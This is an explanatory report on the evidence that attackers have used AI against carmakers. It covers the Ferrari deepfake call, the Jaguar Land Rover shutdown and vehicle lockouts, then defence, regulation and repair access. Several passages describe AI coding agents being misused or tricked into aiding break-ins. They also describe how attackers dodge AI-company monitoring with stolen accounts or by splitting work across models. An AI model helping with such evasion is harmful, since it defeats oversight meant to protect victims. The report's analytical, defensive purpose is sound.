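No public evidence proves that attackers have used AI to break into a carmaker. The closest case is an attempted fraud against Ferrari in 2024, in which a caller probably used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice. Attackers have shut down a carmaker's factories, stolen customer data and left drivers unable to start their cars, but published accounts of those attacks don't mention the attackers using AI.

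The table sorts the main cases by the evidence of AI use. "Established" means somebody has examined direct records of AI use, such as an AI company's logs or files recovered from the attacker. "Alleged" means a victim, investigator or attacker says AI was involved, but no such records are public. "No sign" means only that public accounts don't mention AI.

| Evidence that attackers used AI | Incidents |
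|---|---|
| Established | None known at a carmaker |
| Alleged | Call imitating Ferrari's chief executive, July 2024 |
| No sign | Lockouts of imported cars in Russia, mid-2025 |
| No sign | Jaguar Land Rover shutdown, August 2025 |
| No sign | Theft of a global carmaker's customer data, September 2025 |
| No sign | Attack on a Russian car-alarm provider, January 2026 |
| No sign | Attack on the US breath-test lock provider Intoxalock, March 2026 |

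### Cases where AI use was proved

Investigators have found direct records of attackers using AI outside the car industry. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican government organisations. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* reports that the security company Gambit recovered material showing how the attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Live Science, more than 1,000 requests to the AI tools led to over 5,000 commands. Investigators can use such records to match the attacker's requests with what happened on the victim's computers.

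AI companies hold similar records for their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The victims of the hacking cases included an airline, a retailer and several software providers, but Anthropic mentions no carmaker. In the nearest case, which involved an energy company, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Even if they could, this would not have let them control a car.

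Carmakers could still be among the victims. Some of the criminals broke into software suppliers and took data from thousands of their customers, which Anthropic doesn't list. Another criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. A collection that large probably included carmakers' apps, and Shah and Curry started their attack on two carmakers with apps of this kind. The report doesn't cover everyone Anthropic's users attacked, since Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases.

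Other published cases don't show attackers using AI against a carmaker either. In August 2026, Russian-speaking hackers tricked the AI coding assistant Cursor into helping them attack at least seven companies. The only victim identified in OECD's *Hackers Exploit SpaceX's Cursor AI to Breach Seven Companies* (2026) is a Belgian chemical firm.

### The Ferrari call

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from Benedetto Vigna, the company's chief executive. They mentioned a big acquisition and asked for the executive's help. ITPro Today's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO* (2024), a Bloomberg story, reports that the messages didn't come from Vigna's usual business number and that the profile picture showed Vigna but wasn't his usual one. The sender urged the executive to sign a non-disclosure agreement at once and claimed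 that Italy's market regulator and stock exchange already knew about the deal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*.

The executive then got a phone call in a voice like Vigna's. The caller said the deal had complications related to China and required a currency hedge, which protects against changes in exchange rates, Firstpost reports. The executive noticed that the caller's intonation was slightly mechanical and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Ferrari opened an internal investigation and declined to comment, according to The Star's *Ferrari narrowly dodges deepfake scam simulating deal-hungry CEO* (2024).

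The evidence that the caller used AI is good but indirect. Bloomberg saw the messages, but its account of the call comes from unnamed people. There seems to be no public recording of the call, and nobody seems to have publicly identified the software. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the developer of the voice-cloning technology as unknown. A human mimic could have made the call, but the mechanical sound makes that less likely.

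If the caller did use AI, it replaced a rare skill, since few people can imitate a particular person well enough to fool a colleague. Voice-cloning software mainly needs recordings, and a chief executive's speeches are easy to find. The rest of the scheme took some knowledge of business, although a chatbot could have helped with that too.

The caller failed because no software could supply the details of a private conversation. Asking a question like the executive's is an easy defence, but it only works if the employee is suspicious enough to ask, and a newer voice model might not sound mechanical enough to raise suspicion.

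One failed attempt is weak evidence of how often such frauds work. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about successful frauds, and this attempt became public only because people told a reporter. A similar attempt against the advertising company WPP, reported in May 2024, also failed. No later voice or video fraud against a car company, dealer or supplier seems to have become public in comparable detail.

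### The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown

The hackers who attacked Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in 2025 used no social engineering, meaning that they didn't trick anyone into letting them in, according to Ashish Shrestha, JLR's security chief at the time (Muncaster, 2026, *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*). For months, the attack had looked like another case of voice fraud, as news outlets widely reported that hackers had phoned employees, pretended to be colleagues and obtained passwords.

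The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) began at the end of August 2025 and stopped production for five weeks. JLR normally built about 5,000 vehicles a week, so it lost production of roughly 25,000 vehicles. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit, counted 5,000 affected businesses, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). It estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Auto Express' *Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack was costliest in British history*). JLR itself lost about $350 million.

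A loose group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility. One of the groups behind that name was suspected of attacks on British retailers in which hackers had deceived staff. That may explain the story about phone calls. But in June 2026, the New York Times reported that investigators had traced the attack to a group of Russian hackers. Its article, also published in The Star as *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), relied on five unnamed people familiar with the investigation. They didn't know whether the Russian government had ordered or approved the attack.

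According to that account, the hackers got in through flaws in ageing technology. In June 2025, a Jordanian hacker, who had broken in separately, published an internal JLR network address. JLR responded by updating its software and rebuilding a vulnerable old server that its factories depended on, but the Russian group was already inside. In August, the group released ransomware with an encryption method that some experts had never seen. The group told JLR not to contact the authorities and said it would be in touch within 72 hours, but it apparently never asked for money.

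None of these accounts mentions AI. One expert called the encryption "mind-blowing", but a skilled programmer can write unusual code without AI. People close to the case took the methods as a sign of a capable group, perhaps with state support, but Anthropic argues that a sophisticated attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because AI gives small groups abilities that once required a large team.

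Criminals were already using AI agents by then. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*. So the JLR hackers could have used an agent, but no public evidence suggests that they did.

The investigators would probably have recognised any signs of AI. They included Google's Mandiant unit and the security company Palo Alto Networks, which have both since published work on AI-assisted attacks. But the investigation was still open in June 2026 and JLR wouldn't discuss it, so the investigators' silence on AI is only weak evidence that the attackers didn't use it.

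It is hard to infer from the size of an attack whether the attackers used AI. The JLR attack was Britain's costliest cyberattack, yet there is no sign that it involved AI. The Ferrari fraud probably did, and it apparently cost the company nothing.

### Attacks that left drivers stranded

Three other incidents affected cars directly. In mid-2025, some owners of Chinese-made cars in Russia found that strangers had taken over the accounts that controlled the cars' doors and engines. The maker didn't officially sell the cars outside China, and its app accepted only Chinese phone numbers, so importers registered cars with temporary numbers or other people's numbers. Whoever ended up with the number could lock the owner out and demand money.

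Ligun (2025), in *When Grey-Market Loopholes Leave Cars Open to Ransom*, concluded that this "wasn't a coordinated cyberattack" but the result of unofficial imports and weak registration rules. Ligun works for Upstream, a company that sells security monitoring for connected cars. Five months later, Upstream's *Ransomware Attacks on Automotive and Smart Mobility More Than Doubled in 2025* (2026) presented what appears to be the same case as evidence that ransom attacks were spreading to vehicles. Some of the culprits may have cloned SIM cards, which takes a little skill, but others needed only an expired phone number, which a beginner could have used without AI.

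In January 2026, attackers disrupted the servers of a Russian company that provides car alarms and remote access. *Control Plane Under Attack* (Levi, 2026) describes drivers who couldn't unlock their cars, start them or turn off the alarm. Some accounts also described engines stalling while the car was moving, but Levi says these are hard to verify.

Two months later, an attack on Intoxalock had a similar effect in the United States. The company provides ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Its devices need to contact its servers regularly, and some cars wouldn't start even after the driver passed. daily.dev's *Connected Vehicle Cyberattack Exposes Hidden Risks* reports hundreds of stranded drivers, while Upstream reports about 150,000 disabled devices.

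The attackers in these last two cases didn't need to understand how a car works. They disrupted a company's servers, and the cars that depended on those servers failed. Neither account mentions AI, but if AI helps unskilled people attack ordinary companies, it could also help them immobilise cars without any of the work that made the Jeep attack so hard.

### Attacks on customer data, dealers and suppliers

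In September 2025, a global carmaker confirmed that attackers had stolen the names, email addresses and phone numbers of millions of customers. According to Upstream's *The “Billion Dollar Automotive Cyber Club” Highlights a Wake-Up Call for OEMs*, the attackers used stolen access tokens, which work in place of a password, to get in through an AI-powered customer service product. The AI belonged to the carmaker's supplier, and nothing in the account shows that the attackers used any themselves, although the incident could easily be counted as an "AI attack".

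More ordinary break-ins show no sign of AI either, and criminals were attacking companies in this way long before AI agents existed. CBT News reports that hackers got into Hyundai AutoEver, which runs computer systems for Hyundai, and that the company said the breach affected only a small number of users. VicOne's *Spate of Ransomware Attacks Targets Automotive Industry in Early 2025* describes attacks on dealers and suppliers, including one in which a gang called Lynx published stolen data to pressure its victim.

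Suppliers may still be where AI makes the most difference. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's Analytics told WardsAuto that many small suppliers lack the money or staff for advanced security. An attacker with an AI agent could try hundreds of them with little effort and might need to breach only one to reach a carmaker's data. This is a forecast and doesn't describe an actual attack.

### Why more incidents don't mean more AI

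Upstream publishes the best-known annual count of cyberattacks on the car industry. It found 494 publicly reported incidents in 2025, 44 percent of which involved ransomware. The number of ransomware incidents more than doubled from 2024. Upstream's chief executive, Yoav Levy, says AI is helping attackers move faster and on a larger scale, but the company didn't report in its announcement how many of the 494 incidents were ones in which attackers used AI.

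Upstream separately claims that carmakers' own use of AI gives attackers more ways in. That could be true even if no attacker had ever used a chatbot. News coverage tended to merge the two claims. WardsAuto reported that the industry's early adoption of AI had opened it to "a sharp spike in cyberattacks". It also reported that attacks overall had more than doubled, although Upstream's announcement says this only of ransomware. The headline of Insurance Business' *Automotive ransomware more than doubled* calls AI "partly to blame".

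The number of public reports can also rise without any increase in attacks. ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* (2026) suggests that the 494 reports are a small fraction of the real total. If there were 5,000 attacks every year and the share made public rose from 5 to 10 percent, the number of reports would double from 250 to 500.

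Counts of the same trend also differ. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, found that public ransomware incidents in the car industry rose by almost 50 percent, while Upstream found that they more than doubled. The two companies probably define the industry differently or search different sources. If the method can change the result that much, the counts can't isolate the effect of AI.

Criminals may also have turned to carmakers for other reasons. Moody's Ratings told WardsAuto that, of the sectors it rates, the car industry had the highest share of companies with a recent cyber incident, and that these companies' use of basic protections was uneven. Carmakers are also attractive targets for extortion, with or without AI, because a stopped factory loses money every hour.

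Upstream, VicOne and Halcyon all sell protection, so they benefit when carmakers worry about attacks. *The GenAI Arms Race is Here* (Yarkoni, 2024), published on Upstream's website in March of that year, already argued that AI lowers the barriers for attackers. It cites no attack on a car company and ends by advertising Upstream's own AI product. The claim may still be right. Upstream's counts are useful for showing things like which systems attackers target, but they don't measure how much AI contributed.

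### Why AI use is hard to detect

After a break-in, a company can usually see some of the commands that ran on its computers and the files taken from them. A command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The attacker's conversation with the model is stored on the attacker's computer or the AI company's servers, and someone has to connect it to the break-in.

Attackers can make that connection harder to find. Anthropic describes an activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity seemed to come from those customers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers can also run open models on their own computers, where no AI company can watch them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes others who use several models for different parts of the work, so each company may see only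 a harmless-looking piece.

Speed can suggest that an attacker used AI, but ordinary attack programs are fast too. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which AI agents did work that would normally take people about two weeks. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker also told investigators about using AI. This supports the finding, but a criminal demanding money has an incentive to seem as dangerous as possible.

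Even when investigators have an attacker's code, they may not be certain that AI helped write it. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a zero-day exploit that the company "believes" criminals developed with AI. Google has high confidence in this, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), but it is still a judgement.

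Evidence of AI use may be even harder to get in car thefts. Police who catch a thief with a relay device or CAN injector can study the device, but they may not be able to tell whether its designer used AI to write the software. The thief who bought it probably wouldn't know either.

Proof that an attacker used AI also wouldn't show that they lacked skill. Two of the hackers in Anthropic's report were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company.

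### No confirmed AI-assisted attack on a vehicle

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal using AI to attack a vehicle, whether moving or parked. How much this matters depends on how likely such a case would be to come to light. If a is the share of attacks that use AI, c is the chance that proof of it becomes public, and n is the number of attacks, then:

chance of seeing no confirmed case = (1 − a × c)ⁿ

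Nobody knows how often proof comes out when attackers use AI, so the lack of a confirmed case at a carmaker could be strong or weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Upstream's count for 2025 includes roughly 217 ransomware incidents. If attackers used AI in a fifth of them and proof came out in 1 percent of those cases, there would be a 65 percent chance of seeing no confirmed case. If proof came out in 10 percent, the chance would be about 1 percent.

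There are too few attacks that disable or take over vehicles to draw a conclusion from them. Even at the higher rate of proof, three such incidents would have a 94 percent chance of producing no confirmed case of AI use.

The absence of visible, widespread attacks is more informative. If AI had let many beginners interfere with the brakes or steering of strangers' cars, there would be crashes, insurance claims and recalls, even if nobody could prove AI was involved. The Kia and Hyundai thefts showed up clearly in insurance data within months. Nothing similar has appeared for remote attacks on moving cars, which is fairly good evidence that AI hasn't made them common.

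It is weaker evidence that such attacks are still too hard for beginners. Disabling a stranger's brakes earns a criminal nothing, so few people may have tried. Beginners have also had little time, since agents that could complete whole attacks on ordinary computer systems only went on general sale in 2026. Investigations also take time. Gambit published its findings on the Mexican attacks about two months after they ended, and the report blaming Russian hackers for the JLR shutdown came out ten months after the attack. If someone used an agent against a carmaker in autumn 2026, the evidence might not become public until well into 2027.

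## Does AI help the defenders of cars as much as the attackers?

AI probably helps carmakers at least as much as attackers where the carmaker has the source code and can fix a flaw quickly, as with servers and cars still in development. Attackers may gain more on cars already on the road, because a carmaker can find a flaw in an afternoon but still need years to fix it in every car. No one seems to have measured whether attackers or carmakers gain more overall, so both sides of the debate rely on expert opinion.

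### The Japanese carmakers' warning

At a Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) press conference on automated driving in September 2026, a journalist asked how the American debate about restricting or encouraging AI would affect the association's plans. Keiji Yamamoto of Toyota, who chairs a JAMA committee on future mobility, said that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, had sharply increased the threat.

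Delorme (2026), in *L'IA sait maintenant trouver les failles de votre voiture*, reports that Yamamoto was concerned about attacks on vehicles from outside. Yamamoto was also concerned that when a maker has an advanced model analyse a car's software during development, the analysis can expose the software's weaknesses, and concluded that keeping code confidential was a security issue in its own right.

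A maker that finds flaws before a car goes on sale can fix them, but the second concern makes sense if the code or the results get out. An engineer who uses another company's model may have to send it the code, and a stolen list of a car's flaws would spare an attacker the hardest part of the search.

JAMA had only begun discussing what to do about either problem. Delorme cites no incident or figure to support the warning, which is about AI and hacking in general and doesn't single out unskilled attackers.

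In July, JAMA and the Japanese parts makers' association had sent suppliers a more specific letter. *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策強化のお願い* (2026), a request for stronger security as AI improves, names Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It describes such models as useful for defence but warns that criminals could use them to attack faster and on a larger scale.

The letter asks suppliers to fix known flaws quickly, starting with systems that can be reached from the internet, such as web servers and the equipment staff use to log in remotely. It also asks senior managers to take charge, because an urgent fix may mean shutting down a system the business needs. The advice is sensible whether or not attackers use AI. It covers company computers and not the software in cars, so it would help more against an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover than one like the Jeep attack.

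### The panel at WCX

Car security specialists on a panel at WCX, the 2026 conference of the engineering society SAE, expected both more attacks and better defences. Mobility Engineering's *AI Excites and Scares Cybersecurity Professionals at WCX* reports that the panellists agreed AI tools let people without deep hacking skills create attacks. Louis Nguyen of the engineering firm FEV said that someone who knows only a little about cars could now use an AI agent to make up for missing expertise in several subjects.

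Nguyen's attacker is not a complete beginner. The claim fits the evidence that AI can supply general knowledge of car security, but it is the panellists' professional judgement, and the article cites no test of it.

Victor Murray of the Southwest Research Institute predicted a "parabolic increase" in attacks but called the overall change "a net positive". Murray was talking about software-defined vehicles, in which a few powerful computers replace many small ones, rather than about AI. Murray thought these cars' resemblance to ordinary servers would attract a new group of attackers, which could happen without any help from AI.

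The same design could also make cars easier to defend. Wills Frantz of Ford said that it exposes more of the car to attack, including driver-assistance systems, but allows much stronger central control than today's separate systems. Hojun Choi of Hyundai said that makers can fix these cars quickly with wireless updates. Both advantages apply mainly to new cars, and people driving ten-year-old cars get neither.

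### Who can search the code first

A carmaker starts with a big advantage because it can give an AI model the source code, the design documents and a test bench, while an outsider usually has to extract the firmware and reverse-engineer it. DefenseWeaver and STAF were built for defenders, and CyberLLM found most of the planted flaws when it had the source code.

Access to source code gives carmakers only a limited advantage over attackers. They buy many control units from suppliers, who may not share the code. AI agents are also getting better at reading firmware without the source code, so keeping it secret slows attackers down less than it used to.

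Finding most of the flaws may not be enough either. If N flaws remain in a car and an attacker has a chance q of finding each one, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose a car has 100 flaws and the maker finds and fixes 70. An expert attacker with a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw is almost certain to find at least one before the repairs, and still has a 96 percent chance afterwards. For a beginner with a 1 percent chance per flaw, the repairs cut the chance of finding at least one from 63 to 26 percent. The repairs therefore protect much better against beginners than against experts.

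The formula assumes that the maker and the attacker find flaws independently, but a beginner who relies entirely on a public AI model will tend to find whatever that model finds easily. If the maker has already run the same model on the source code and fixed the flaws it found, the beginner may find very little. This is the best argument that AI favours defenders against unskilled attackers, but it holds only if the maker runs the search and fixes what it finds. The default passwords and missing login checks in carmakers' servers suggest that some makers had not done even simple checks.

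Searching for flaws with an AI model also works only until a better model comes out. The maker can search again with the new model, but by then it may have sold the car.

### Two hours or two years

Documented repair times differ enormously depending on where the flaw is.

| Flaw | Where the maker applied the fix | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Login systems of two carmakers, 2026 | Server | About two hours after the report |
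| Subaru's staff portal, 2024 | Server | Within 24 hours of the report |
| Unnamed carmaker's dealer portal, 2025 | Server | About a week |
| Jeep, 2015 | Mobile network and individual cars | Nine months from the first report to the recall |
| Hyundai ignition weakness, 2023 | Individual cars | 41 percent of eligible cars updated after 22 months |

Some of these figures make the server repairs look faster because they leave out the time before anyone reported the flaw. The two hours began when Shah and Curry told the companies, but the default password could have been there for years. A defender with an AI agent could shorten that earlier period by looking for such mistakes every day.

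The Jeep figure starts from Miller and Valasek's first report, but Fiat Chrysler announced the recall only about two months after learning that the attack worked over the mobile network. The company sent owners a USB stick with new software, which they could install themselves or have a dealer install. Sprint, the mobile operator, blocked the traffic that the attack needed, which protected cars whose owners hadn't installed the update. Makers can sometimes contain a flaw this way, but only if the attack has to pass through a network or server where someone can block it, so this wouldn't stop a thief with a CAN injector.

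A rough calculation shows how much repair speed matters. If a million cars depend on a flawed server that is repaired two hours after the flaw is reported, the exposure is about 83,000 car-days. If the flaw is in the cars themselves, and the share repaired rises steadily to 41 percent over 22 months, the exposure is about 530 million car-days, more than 6,000 times as much. After those 22 months, 590,000 cars would still have the flaw.

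Wireless updates can reduce the second figure a lot, but they don't make a car as easy to fix as a server. Many older cars can update their maps or dashboard over a mobile connection but not their brakes or door locks. The maker also has to test a fix more carefully than a website's operator would, because an error in a braking unit could cause a crash rather than an outage. Some owners will put off the update, and some cars will be out of range.

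Releasing a fix can help attackers for a while. Someone with both the old and new firmware can compare them to see what the maker changed, which points to the flaw in cars that haven't been updated. This used to take an experienced reverse engineer. Bajaj and colleagues' agents could already check whether a device still had known flaws in its open-source software, so beginners may increasingly be able to use other people's discoveries. The risk is much smaller for a maker that repairs its whole fleet in a week than for one that takes two years.

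### Cars outlast the models that tested them

The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old. A car model designed in 2022 and sold until 2029 could therefore still be common in the early 2040s, when attackers will have AI that did not exist when the carmaker tested the original design.

Carmakers could use each new generation of AI to search their old code for flaws. The search would probably be cheap, but the maker would need to have kept the code, the tools that turn it into firmware and some working control units. Some of these may be lost if a supplier has gone out of business. An old control unit may also have too little memory for stronger protection, in which case the only complete repair is a new part.

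Age sometimes protects a car by accident. When American mobile operators shut down their 3G networks in 2022, many older cars lost their connection to the maker's servers. Neither attackers nor the maker could reach them over that connection any longer. Attacks by radio, by cable or through the dashboard's USB port still worked.

### What makers must do after selling a car

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to keep their risk assessments current after a model is approved, watch for new threats to cars that are already registered, and check whether the existing protections still work against them. They must deal "within a reasonable timeframe" with any threat that requires a response. They must also report their findings at least once a year to the authority that approved the car. If the authority finds the response inadequate, it can withdraw the certificate for the maker's security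 management system. The maker needs that certificate to get new models approved.

ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to do much of this work. It requires a company to collect information about threats, decide which matter, analyse the flaws and plan its response to incidents. The company must also have a way to tell customers when it stops providing security support. Neither document sets a minimum number of years for updates, although the regulation defines the period after production as lasting until no car of that type is still in use.

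Neither mentions AI reducing the skill an attack requires, but the duty to reassess seems to cover it. If a maker accepted a risk because only an expert could carry out the attack, and there is good evidence that a less skilled person with an AI agent now can, the assessment is out of date. In the earlier garage example, such a change raised the risk value from 2 to 3.

That doesn't require the maker to change the car. It may decide the new risk is acceptable, or that a check on its servers is enough, but it has to convince the authority. The wording leaves room for disagreement about how much evidence should trigger a new assessment. A maker could argue that no trial has shown a novice carrying out the attack, and the authority could reply that the maker is supposed to respond to threats before someone gets hurt.

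A carmaker that looks only at the feasibility rating may also see no reason to act, because attacks on backends can already have the highest rating.

Yearly reporting is also slow compared with AI progress. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task a model can complete would grow nearly sixfold in a year. But the regulation tells makers to report more often when necessary, so a conscientious maker could reassess early when a much stronger model is released.

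The regulation's biggest gap is older cars. In the European Union, it has applied to new types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024, but it doesn't cover cars sold before their makers had to comply. The United States doesn't apply it. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 instead of redesigning its electronics to meet the rules, but the Macans it had already sold stayed on the road. Safety recalls can still cover older cars, but a recall usually requires the maker or a regulator to identify a specific defect, and a general improvement in attackers' tools doesn't count as a defect.

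### Limits on the AI models

AI companies can make their models less useful to attackers by training them to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what people do with them, or restricting who can use them.

Refusals by AI models probably hinder beginners most, because an expert can do the refused step by hand, while a beginner may have to give up. But refusals also hinder defenders, because a security tester and a thief may make the same request. A copy of a door unit's firmware doesn't show whether the user works for the carmaker, owns the car or plans to steal one.

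Monitoring has a similar weakness, though it can reveal patterns across requests. An account that attacks several carmakers' servers looks more suspicious than one that studies a single dashboard unit. Work on a physical part is harder to judge, since owners and independent researchers do it legally. Monitoring also fails when attackers use stolen accounts, as the activist in Anthropic's report did. The AI company may also notice an attack only after it has succeeded.

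Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview in April 2026 by letting only selected organisations use it, to give defenders a head start. It is unclear whether any carmakers have access. In its letter, JAMA tells suppliers that such models could strengthen their defences, but it doesn't say that they can use one. In November, Japan planned to ask American AI companies for early information about software flaws, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. If that information reaches carmakers, it could help them even if they never get the models.

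Carmakers can also benefit when other companies have access to restricted AI models. Many dashboard units run Linux, so if a software company uses such a model to find and fix a Linux flaw, carmakers can use the fix. They still have to adapt it, test it and install it in their cars, and in the meantime anyone can learn about the flaw from the published fix.

How long a head start lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are some months behind the best models. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and no company can monitor what they do with it. In Pi and colleagues' tests, the open models were worse at planning car attacks than the proprietary ones, but newer models have since overtaken both.

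If restricting access to strong AI models kept them from most beginners for six months, a carmaker that can repair its servers in a day could use that time to search every website and dealer portal with such a model. For a control unit that needs a workshop visit, six months might only be long enough to test a fix. Restricting access therefore protects backends much better than it protects old cars.

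### Secrecy and independent garages

If carmakers respond to AI by locking down their software, independent mechanics may find it harder to repair cars. Delorme notes that garages already have trouble accessing the software they need. In Quebec, the CEST, a public commission on ethics in science and technology, found that locked software was already limiting independent repair.

A security measure can become a commercial barrier, as a European court case shows. A few years after the Jeep attack, Fiat Chrysler began fitting its cars with a gateway that blocked diagnostic tools from making changes unless the user had registered, connected to the company's server and paid a subscription. The repair chains ATU and Carglass objected, and the company defended the gateway as a protection against hacking. In October 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that carmakers could not impose conditions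 on independent garages beyond those in EU law.

An open diagnostic port helps attackers as well as mechanics. But a carmaker that decides who may repair its cars can charge for permission or steer customers to its own dealers.

A similar dispute in Massachusetts led to a partial compromise. Voters there approved a law in 2020 that gave owners and independent garages remote access to cars' diagnostic data. In June 2023, the US road safety agency told carmakers not to comply, because an attacker might use the same access to control steering or brakes remotely. Two months later, it accepted that carmakers could provide the access over a short-range wireless link instead, which would let a mechanic next to the car work on it without giving distant attackers a way in.

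People in this dispute often confuse secret code with secret keys. Mechanics need to read faults, fit parts and make the car accept them, which may require permission from the maker's server but seldom requires the car's source code. A maker can protect the keys used to grant that permission and still grant it to any qualified garage. The EU has a similar scheme for theft-related work, which requires independent garages to pass a background check before they can use functions such as programming new car keys.

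As AI agents get better at reading firmware, carmakers have less reason to keep code secret but just as much reason to protect cryptographic keys. A carmaker that relies on secret code would therefore be burdening garages for protection that is getting weaker.

Locking out independent garages could also delay security fixes. Older cars are the most likely to need updates by cable, and their owners often use these garages instead of the maker's dealers. If the garage can't install an update, the car may stay vulnerable until its owner makes a separate trip to a dealer, which many will never do.
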